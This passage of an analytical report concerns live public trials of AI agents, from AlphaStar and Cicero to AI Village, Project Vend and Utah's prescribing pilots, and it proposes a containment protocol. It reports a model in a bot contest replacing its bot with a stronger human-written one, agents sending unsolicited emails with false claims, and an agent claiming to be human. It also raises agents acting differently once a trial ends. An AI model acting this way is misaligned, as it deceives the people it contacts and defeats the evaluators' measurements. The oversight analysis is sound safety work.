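An opt-in pool makes the effects on players fairly easy to study. When AlphaStar was looking for a game, the matchmaking system chose, largely by chance, one of several suitable people who had opted in. Blizzard could have compared the people who got AlphaStar with others in the pool of similar rating who got a human opponent at the same time. It could have checked how many in each group came back the following week, how much they played and how often they reported opponents for cheating.

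AlphaStar's 360 games would have been enough to find a fairly large effect. If 90% of comparable players normally returned within a week, a drop to 85% among 360 different opponents would probably have shown up, but a drop to 89% would not.

Game statistics cannot show how people felt, so a developer would also have to ask them. Meta wrote to all of Cicero's opponents after the test and could have asked whether they minded. It could have surveyed a random half of them just before telling them the truth and the other half just after, to separate the effect of playing the agent from the effect of finding out.

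## How well does a game contain an agent?

A game limits what an agent's moves can do, but an agent in a public match can affect people in other ways. AlphaStar and DeepNash could do little except play, because their neural networks only chose moves. Cicero also sent messages to the other players, and the rules of Diplomacy hardly restrict what players can write. If the agent is a language model that can run code, most of the limits have to come from the computer it runs on.

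A game is partly a closed world. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, a post for Google DeepMind, describe game worlds as "constrained yet rich". In Stratego, the rules settle what every move does, losing injures nobody, and the next match starts from a fresh board. An agent that can only choose among Stratego moves cannot do anything else, however strong it becomes. This containment is a big advantage over trying out a new agent on a road or in a hospital, but it covers only the agent's moves.

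### The routes out of a game

An agent's behavior can reach beyond a match in at least six ways:

- Moves decide who wins, so they change people's ratings and ranking places.
- Text goes to a person, who may believe it, take offense at it or act on it after the match.
- The software connection determines what the agent can send to the game's server and to the computer it runs on. An interface that accepts only game commands allows far less than control of an ordinary computer.
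- Data about the match goes back to the developer, including replays, chat logs and the times at which someone was playing.
- Learning lets the people an agent meets change how it treats the people it meets next.
- Goods and money give a result a value outside the game. In the space game EVE Online, for example, players can buy an item called PLEX with real money and trade it for the game's own currency, so a player whom an agent swindled could lose something with a price in dollars.

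The table shows how far each route was open in three of the hidden tests.

| Route | AlphaStar | DeepNash | Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | Changed ratings; a cap limited the rate of actions | Changed ratings and took a ranking place | Changed league scores and won a tournament |
| Text to people | None from the network, though its accounts sent a greeting | None from the network | 5,277 messages in free text, after filtering |
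| Software connection | Game commands only | Stratego moves only; unclear whether a person or a program entered them | Orders and messages, through an interface that redacted incoming text |
| Data to the developer | Replays, without usernames, user IDs or chat | Game records, some of them published | Conversations, some of them published with consent |
| Learning from opponents | None during the test | None reported | None reported during the league, but earlier players' messages trained it |
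| Goods or money | None reported | None reported | None reported |

### The limits on AlphaStar

Vinyals and colleagues estimated that AlphaStar had about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step. Each was a game command, such as sending units to a particular spot or constructing a building, and none could be used to send an email. The number of options is therefore a poor measure of containment.

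DeepMind placed a monitoring layer between the network and the game. The network proposed an action, and the layer passed on at most 22 non-duplicate actions in each five-second window. That is 4.4 actions a second, or 264 a minute if the agent kept it up. StarCraft II counts actions differently, so its own figures are not directly comparable with the cap:

| Effective actions per minute, by race | AlphaStar | Human players |
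|---|---|---|
| Average | 183 to 211 | 165 to 205 |
| Maximum | 571 to 823 | 873 to 4,166 |

AlphaStar's actions also took effect about 110 milliseconds after the observations they were based on. The agent chose in advance when to observe the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be slow to notice unexpected events.

These limits were meant to make the contest fair. Earlier StarCraft bots had issued tens of thousands of commands a minute, which lets a program win battles that no human could. The cap did nothing to protect anyone outside the match, but it is a good example of how to build a barrier because it was applied outside the network. Training could improve how AlphaStar used its 22 actions but could not raise the limit.

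The cap also did not weaken the agent. In a simplified version of the training, an agent with the normal cap had an internal rating of 1,540, one with half the allowance had 1,536, and one with no cap had only 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that uncapped agents may spend more effort on perfecting the control of individual units and less on learning varied strategies.

Blizzard gave players an inaccurate description of one of AlphaStar's limits. It told them in a notice that AlphaStar could only move units to places within its camera view. According to Vinyals and colleagues, only certain actions, such as constructing buildings, needed a target inside the view, and AlphaStar could target places outside it more precisely than a person can. The error was harmless in a StarCraft match, but in a test with higher stakes, people might rely on such a description to decide whether to take part.

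AlphaStar's parameters were frozen, so an opponent who played strangely or lost on purpose could not change how it played the next person.

The network's accounts sent almost no chat messages, because the network had no way to write them. But the accounts did send "gl hf", so DeepMind's staff or a script could use the chat even though the network could not. A developer who wants to contain a test has to consider every person and program that can use the account, including its own employees.

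Match data was the most open route out of the game. Packt Hub says DeepMind would use each match's replay, map, race, date, time and length, along with the player's skill level and rating. Even without names or chat, someone with access to a player's match history might be able to find the game from its time, map and length.

### Why free text is the widest opening

The rules of a game limit what a move can do, but the effect of a message depends on the person who reads it. A message can insult or mislead a player without changing anything on the board. The agent can also use messages to ask for things outside the game, such as a phone number or a conversation on another site.

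Cicero's language model could write about almost anything. Brown and colleagues started with a 2.7-billion-parameter model already trained on internet text, then trained it further on Diplomacy messages. The planner gave the model the moves to write about but did not specify the rest of the message, so the model could add remarks like the one about Cicero's girlfriend.

Cicero's messages went through several filters before reaching players. An ensemble of 16 classifiers blocked about 53% of candidate messages as nonsense, and another filter removed a small share as offensive. The 53% figure mainly reflects how often the model wrote something confused or wrong, so it is better evidence that Cicero needed filters than that the filters were good enough. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their measures against toxic language prevented "most, but not all" bad behavior in their experiments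 with people. If one in a thousand of the messages Cicero sent in the league had been offensive, players would have received about five.

Some problems show up only across several messages. Cicero tended to call other players "he". It learned this from its training messages, where 75% of the pronouns the team searched for were masculine and 1% were feminine. A filter for offensive words would pass each of Cicero's messages, even though together they could repeatedly misgender a player.

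Players' messages can also give the agent personal information, such as a name or where someone lives. A language model can sometimes repeat passages from its training data, so one player's details could reach a stranger. webDiplomacy therefore redacted such details automatically before giving Meta the training games, and the interface did the same to incoming messages during live play. The developers also blocked Cicero from producing the markers that stood for redacted text.

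The team checked the redaction software against 100 games redacted by hand, and it had missed nothing. This is good evidence, but if the 100 games were a random sample, the result is also compatible with failures in up to about 3% of games, or roughly 1,200 of the 40,408 used for training. If the developers had adjusted the software until it passed on those 100 games, the evidence would be weaker.

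Brown and colleagues also argue that Cicero's potential to manipulate through its planned moves was limited to a board game. They warn that someone could use similar techniques to defraud people, and they call for more research before anyone deploys such techniques in the real world. They are right that Cicero had no reason to try to get anybody's password, because its planner valued only positions on the board. But the protection came from Cicero's narrow goal, not from the chat window, which would have carried a request for a password as easily as an offer of support in Belgium.

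### Tay and learning from the public

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case of the public changing how an AI system behaved after its release. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay wrote in the style of a young American and was supposed to adapt to the people who talked to it. Some users coordinated to get it to say offensive things, and it soon posted racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

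Learning is only partly established as the cause of Tay's offensive posts, though people often tell the story that way. In many of the worst posts, Tay was repeating text that users had told it to repeat. It produced other offensive posts without such a prompt, but Microsoft did not publish enough about the system for outsiders to tell how much of this came from learning that day.

Freezing Tay's parameters would have kept one user's abuse from affecting its later conversations with others, but a frozen chatbot can still repeat an insult on request. Cicero had a milder version of this weakness. In one position, a false thank-you from Russia changed its imitation model's prediction of what England would do.

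Microsoft had tested Tay before its release. Peter Lee, who ran the company's research division, wrote afterwards that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked the kind that occurred. He also mentioned XiaoIce, an earlier Microsoft chatbot with about 40 million users in China, but the company's good experience there had not prepared it for what users would do to Tay.

Among the agents tested on ladders, TavernAgent came closest to learning from the public, because its opponents' games shaped later versions. But those opponents could only influence how it played cards, so the worst they could do was make it play badly. Learning from strangers is much riskier when the agent also writes to strangers, as Tay did.

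### When the player can write and run code

General-purpose language models can now play some games by writing programs. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* (2026) reports that the agents wrote 2,783 programs, or about one every 35 seconds. Nobody could carefully review programs at that rate before they ran.

Minecraft's rules limit what an agent can do inside the game, but the agent runs on a computer that may hold other files, have logged-in accounts or be connected to the internet. An agent with access to these can do things the game's designers did not plan for.

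Moufarek and Bolton describe SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent built on the company's Gemini models. It looks at the screen, plays with ordinary keyboard and mouse controls, and can hold a conversation. It needs no special interface, so it can work with existing games. AlphaStar, however, was restricted to game commands by its special interface. On an unrestricted computer, a keyboard and mouse also work outside the game window, so the developer has to confine an agent like SIMA 2 some other way.

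A StarCraft bot contest in October 2026 shows how a game can fail to contain an agent. In StarSkirmish, run by Kai McPheeters, language models write bots for StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II. The bots play each other and bots written by people. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026) reports that on 2 October the model was struggling against the competition, then downloaded Stardust, one of the strongest bots written by a person, and replaced its own bot with it. McPheeters restored an earlier version of the model's code so that it would not be "contaminated", and let the model continue.

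No unwitting people were playing. All the opponents were programs, and the viewers knew that they were watching AI models compete.

Kotzer relies mainly on public posts by McPheeters and by Rod Breslau, who was watching. The posts support the claims that the model copied Stardust and that McPheeters undid it, but they are not evidence for the headline's claim that the model was "frustrated". It is unclear whether the copy played any games that counted, or whether the model's instructions for the contest forbade outside code.

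That last point affects how serious the incident was. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) describes the related benchmark from the week before, in which the models could read the code of three demonstration bots, so studying other people's code was part of the task. It lists the models' tools, including a command line, but mentions no limit on internet access. A model could have been allowed to look things up but not to submit what it found.

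Still, a model asked to write a bot has not done so if it enters someone else's. The license for *Stardust* also restricts people from doing this. It lets them use the code but forbids them to enter modified copies in StarCraft AI competitions without the author's written consent. The author added this condition because people had flooded tournaments in 2018 with barely altered copies of an earlier bot, Locutus. People had therefore taken the same shortcut before GPT-6 Astra did, which makes its behavior easier to believe but no more acceptable.

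The copy would also have ruined the measurement. The September benchmark set its scale so that Stardust scored 100. A model that entered a working copy would have scored about 100 without showing that it could write a bot.

Two weeks after the incident, McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, described a new version of the benchmark with web tools turned off and no other internet access. He does not mention the incident, so it may not have been the reason for the change. But this is the right kind of barrier, because it restricts what the computer can reach and does not depend on the model's cooperation. GPT-6 Astra still came first under these rules. Its bots, each written in an hour, won only 7% of their games against Stardust and two other top bots, which suggests how much a model could gain by copying one of them.

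On a public ladder, the same behavior would also affect the opponents. If players had opted in to face a particular agent, and the agent found a stronger program and let it play instead, they would be facing something they had not agreed to play and the developer had not checked. McPheeters could undo the change by restoring some files. A ladder's operator could restore players' rating points but not the time they had spent on those games.

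A developer could prevent this substitution by letting the model write its program beforehand, checking the program, and putting only the finished version on the ladder. The program would be about as confined as AlphaStar if it could send only game commands. This doesn't work for testing how the model itself adapts during a match. For that, the model needs a computer with no unnecessary files, accounts or network access, and a separate program that decides which of its commands reach the game.

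### A separate copy of EVE Online

Google DeepMind has chosen a more cautious start for its research on EVE Online. The game has run since 2003, and thousands of people trade, form alliances and go to war in its single shared universe. The results persist for years, so a mistake by an agent could matter for much longer than a lost StarCraft match.

In May 2026, the game's developer became independent under the name Fenris Creations and announced a research partnership with Google DeepMind. GamingOnLinux's *EVE Online developer goes independent as Fenris Creations partners up* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind would test its models on an offline version of the game. In August, Moufarek and Bolton gave the planned order:

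1. The research begins on an offline copy of EVE Online, separate from live players.
2. It then moves to EVE Frontier, another game from the same company, to study how people and agents can coexist.
3. Only when the agents' capabilities are "mature" would the partners consider bringing them into the live EVE Online and EVE Vanguard, a first-person game set in the same universe.

Agents do not meet real players in the first stage, but they presumably will in the second, which is meant to study people and agents together. Moufarek and Bolton do not explain who those people will be, whether they will have to opt in, or whether the agents will be labeled. The third stage is only a possibility.

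Google DeepMind's technology already reaches EVE players through Aura Guidance, which uses Gemini to help beginners and draws on real questions and answers from the game's help channel. It does not compete with anyone, so it raises few of the concerns about hidden opponents, but players may act on its mistakes.

The offline copy removes most of the ways an agent could affect anything outside the game. An agent there cannot insult a stranger, take anyone's ranking place or swindle a player out of goods that cost real money. But only the game is offline, and the agent could still have internet access unless the developers cut that off too. One of the StarSkirmish models fetched a bot from outside, even though the models were playing only against programs.

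The offline copy that provides this safety has no human players. Moufarek and Bolton want to study memory and planning over weeks or months, and the copy may suit that well. But they also want to study negotiation, economics and social behavior, which in EVE Online come from thousands of people with their own plans and grudges. Agents can negotiate with each other in the copy, but Cicero's developers found that an agent trained only against itself did poorly with humans, even in a version of Diplomacy without talking.

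EVE Frontier will probably give better evidence about dealing with people, but it also reopens several ways for containment to fail. The game has programmable structures and an open design that allows the rules to change, so writing code may be part of ordinary play. The research program also aims at continual learning, in which a system keeps acquiring skills as it runs. If agents in EVE Frontier keep learning while they play, which AlphaStar did not do, the people there will be able to shape them, including people who want them to behave badly.

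## What do these tests suggest for live trials of more capable agents?

The game tests are a good model for live trials of more capable agents only if developers recreate the conditions that made the tests fairly harmless. Little was at stake in a match, players could resign, the agent could do almost nothing except play, and the test soon ended. An agent that can send email, spend money or use other people's computers has none of these limits unless developers impose them.

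A developer can recreate the controls used in these tests by restricting what an agent does and switching it off on a chosen day. It is harder to keep the agent's effects as temporary. A frequent StarCraft player soon regains the rating points lost in a defeat, but an email stays in someone's inbox after the agent stops, and a false claim in it can spread.

A way to leave is harder to provide, because it only helps people who know they are in a trial. Someone who gets an unwanted email can delete it only after it has taken up their time, and a pedestrian cannot opt out of sharing the street with driverless cars. The stakes are the hardest to control, since they depend on who the agent reaches and what those people do next.

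### A shop run by an agent

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic let a version of its Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Most customers were staff who knew they were dealing with an AI. Claudius lost money and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

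Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company used newer models, showed Claudius what each item had cost, and opened shops in New York and London. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to check every purchase. Weekly losses became rare. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

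Anthropic also added a second agent as Claudius's manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A second copy of an agent is therefore a poor substitute for independent oversight.

Claudius and its manager still made serious mistakes. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee had become chief executive because it accepted a colleague's unsupported claim about a vote.

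These mistakes did little damage because the trial had most of the protections of a good game test. The customers knew what Claudius was, the sums were small, and people could step in. After some months, staff grew tired of trying to trick it. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try, and they found creative ways to get free goods. A drop in problems late in a trial may only mean that the testers have lost interest.

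### Emails to people who had not agreed

AI Village, run by the nonprofit Sage, gives AI agents from several companies their own computers, internet access and email accounts. The agents have worked together since April 2025, usually on a new goal each week, while the public watches online.

*What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky, November 2025) reports that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails within two weeks to charities and games journalists who had never agreed to take part. The emails promoted a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, and later a puzzle game. Most of them contained false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

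The charity Heifer International answered two of the agents and turned both down. One of those agents then told the others that Heifer had "validated" the tool. The agents exaggerated the claim as they repeated it, and later emails falsely told other charities that Heifer was using the tool around the world.

Tekofsky found no sign in the agents' written reasoning that they intended to lie. One agent's notes contained both Heifer's rejection and the claim that Heifer was a supporter, and Tekofsky thinks the agent did not notice the contradiction. If so, a search for deceptive intentions would have missed the problem, but a person who compared the emails with Heifer's replies would have found it.

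On Christmas Day 2025, the organizers asked the agents to perform random acts of kindness. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, found the email address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, in a public record of changes to Go's code. It sent him a thank-you note, and Pike was furious. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the events from the project's public logs.

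The email included the model's name and a clear notice that Pike was dealing with an AI system, but nobody had asked him whether he wanted to hear from one. Willison argued that the real fault was letting agents email strangers without human review, since everyone knows that agents make mistakes. He also saw people blame Anthropic, which had not run the experiment, because its model's name was on the email.

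The organizers first changed the agents' instructions to forbid unsolicited email. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, admitted that they should probably have done this when the agents began writing to charities. Willison points out that taking away the email accounts would not have been enough, because an agent with open internet access can sign up for another.

By June 2026, agents had to ask the staff before contacting anyone for the first time. According to AI Village, staff approve a message only if it offers substantial value to the recipient, because agents had often overestimated that value or ignored it. This is a much better rule, but it still relies on the agents to obey when staff refuse a request and tell them not to send the message. With AlphaStar, software outside the network blocked any proposed actions over the limit.

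### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets companies test AI on patients under temporary agreements that relax particular state rules. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an app prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. The app's actions are nearly as narrow as a game agent's, because it can only choose from preapproved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne.

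ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports that patients give informed consent and can message a doctor at any time. It also gives the company's account of how review will loosen:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
- For up to 500 patients in the next stage, the app issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
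- After that, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the app has passed to a person.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. To advance a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the app and physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

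The first stage shows what the app would prescribe while protecting patients from its mistakes. A lack of adverse events in this stage is weak evidence that the app is safe, because the physicians should have stopped any dangerous prescriptions. How often they agree with the app is more informative, but 100 patients is a small sample. If physicians would agree with an app 92% of the time in the long run, there would still be about an 18% chance that they agreed with it in at least 95 of 100 cases.

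The last stage is much less sensitive. If reviewers see a random 10% of prescriptions, a mistake that causes no obvious side effect has to occur 22 times before they have a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

Nolla does have evidence from before the pilot. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, its chief medical adviser said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, outside clinicians review each proposal, the state approves the safety benchmarks and audits the company's monthly reports, and the office can end a pilot at any time. A company that misses a benchmark stays at its current stage.

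An earlier Utah pilot shows why outside reviewers need independence. In it, Doctronic's system renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. The state responded the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board had strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*.

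The office that runs these pilots is supposed to foster innovation as well as protect the public, so it benefits from a critic whose only job is to protect the public. The office has since changed Doctronic's agreement. The system was originally due to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but the agreement now requires 250 for each group of medications. The office also removed two drugs from the list. It does not link these changes to the board's letter.

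### Driverless cars

Nolla's patients chose to use the app, but driverless cars also affect pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to a test. A company cannot ask everyone on a road for consent, so a public authority has to decide for them whether the risk is acceptable. The authority also needs the power to reverse that decision.

California used that power on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) that several cars had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

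Waymo has much better safety evidence than any of the game developers had. The company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had. But an average over so many miles is weak evidence about a rare situation like a closed freeway. If Waymo's account is right, California acted on a warning sign before anyone was hurt, and it restricted the cars only on the kind of road where the problem had appeared. Acting early and restricting only the affected activity would also be sensible in a trial of AI agents.

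### What a clean record can establish

Suppose an agent completes $n$ trials without an incident, and that the trials are independent and each carries the same probability $p$ of an incident. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

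The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without an incident | Upper bound on the incident rate |
|---|---|
| 40, as many as Cicero's league games | 7.5% |
| 100, as many as the patients in Nolla's first stage | 3% |
| 360, as many as AlphaStar's ladder games | 0.8% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Whether an incident rate of 0.8% is acceptable depends on the kind of incident. Players will probably put up with an agent that sends a rude message in 0.8% of its matches. But if an agent handles a million purchases a day and 0.8% of them are fraudulent, it will defraud people about 8,000 times daily.

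Even these bounds are often too optimistic. A single false claim about Heifer spread through dozens of the AI Village agents' 300 emails, so the emails were not independent trials. Developers should count separate runs or people instead of messages. Reviewers also miss incidents, and if they notice only half, the true upper bound is twice as high.

The calculation also applies only to the agent and setting that produced the record. A new model, a new tool or different instructions can introduce faults that the old agent did not have. An agent that copes with friendly office staff may still fail with a determined fraudster. A very capable agent might also recognize that it is in a supervised trial and behave differently once the trial ends.

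Doctronic's original rule shows how this can go wrong within a single trial. With 250 prescriptions and no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.2%. But if only 10 of those were for heart drugs, the bound for heart drugs would be 26%. Requiring 250 prescriptions in each group largely solves this.

### A possible protocol

Imagine a company that wants to test an agent that arranges home repairs. The agent emails local plumbers and electricians, compares their quotes and books one of them. The company could run the trial like this:

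1. **Get an independent review before starting.** People who don't work for the company should examine the plan, try to break the agent, and approve the measures of success. In Doctronic's case, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the results from the first five months came from the company's own physicians, and that the state then began an independent review.

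2. **Recruit an opt-in pool on both sides.** The householders will have signed up, but the plumbers and electricians need to agree too, because they will spend time on quotes. The agent should identify itself as an AI and name the company in every message, which EU law probably requires anyway. If the agent needs to contact somebody outside the pool, a person should approve the message first.

3. **Freeze the whole system.** Fixing the model's parameters was enough for AlphaStar, but the AI Village agents keep written notes that last for months, and one false note can affect everything they do later. The company therefore has to fix the instructions and tools as well, and either clear the agent's memory between customers or treat the memory as part of what it is testing. If it changes anything important, it should start counting trials again from zero.

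4. **Limit the agent's channels with separate software.** The agent should write only to addresses on the approved list, and the payment system should refuse anything above a set amount. An instruction not to email strangers depends on the agent following it, whereas a mail server that rejects other addresses does not. As in Utah, a person could approve every message at first and later review messages after the agent had sent them. The reviewers should record every message they block, because those show what the agent would have done by itself.

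5. **Write the stopping rule in advance.** An unauthorized payment might end the trial at once, while three false statements might pause it. Householders and tradespeople should be able to leave at any time, and someone outside the product team should be able to stop the agent. The company also needs to fix the length of the trial beforehand. If it tested five versions that each had a 1% incident rate, and gave each one 100 trials, there would be a 90% chance that at least one had a clean record by luck.

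6. **Debrief everyone the agent dealt with.** The company should tell them what it was testing and correct anything false that the agent told them. If agents had misrepresented a charity as the Village agents did, both the charity and the people who got the emails would need a correction. This should happen within days, because people may act on false information long before a trial ends.

7. **Publish an incident report.** It should give the number of trials for every version, all the incidents, and the near misses that a person or a filter caught. Public logs allowed Willison to work out within a day how an agent had come to email Pike, though the company would have to remove personal details first. The report would also reduce the temptation to hide a single failure. One incident in 360 trials raises the upper bound only from 0.8% to 1.3%.

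Some of these steps matter less when an agent can do little harm. A silent card-playing agent needs an opt-in pool and a frozen version, but hardly needs a payment limit. Utah's office applies a similar principle to medicine. It is less willing to allow a test when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

### Objections to the protocol

Such a trial costs more than releasing an agent without one. AI Village spends about $10,000 a month on computing and infrastructure, and staff time for reviews is extra. But checking messages takes little time at the scale of a trial. A person who spent two minutes on each of the Claude agents' 300 emails would have finished in ten hours, and would probably have caught the false claims about Heifer early. Checking takes much longer when an agent sends thousands of messages a day, but by then the company should have evidence about which messages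 need a human check.

Relying on volunteers is a more serious problem, because they are probably more curious about AI than other people, more patient with its mistakes and better at spotting them. If the agent causes no problems for volunteers, that is only weak evidence that it will cause none for people who are confused, in a hurry or easily pressured. The company can recruit a wider range of people by paying them and offering help with the technology, and can then compare the volunteers with its expected customers. It can also invite people to attack the agent, as Anthropic did with the reporters. None of this fully replaces evidence from ordinary users, so the company should release the agent in stages after the trial.

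A cautious trial may also find faults more slowly. Strict limits prevent some failures, and a trial with few participants will miss rare ones. Anthropic learned about the onion contract because it let Claudius negotiate freely with inventive people. Developers can keep much of this freedom by restricting which proposals take effect rather than what the agent can propose. Claudius could suggest any purchase, for example, but a person had to make the payment.

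Testing agents only in simulations would avoid hurting anyone, but the people who design a simulation have to think of the problems first. Anthropic argues that simulations "only get you so far", and says this is partly why it set up the shop.

If developers skip live trials, customers will be the first people to encounter an agent's remaining faults. Suppose a fault affects one interaction in 200. A trial of 360 interactions would have about an 84% chance of revealing the fault, which would affect about two people on average, all of whom had agreed to take part. If the company released the agent without a trial and it had a million interactions in its first week, the fault would occur about 5,000 times.
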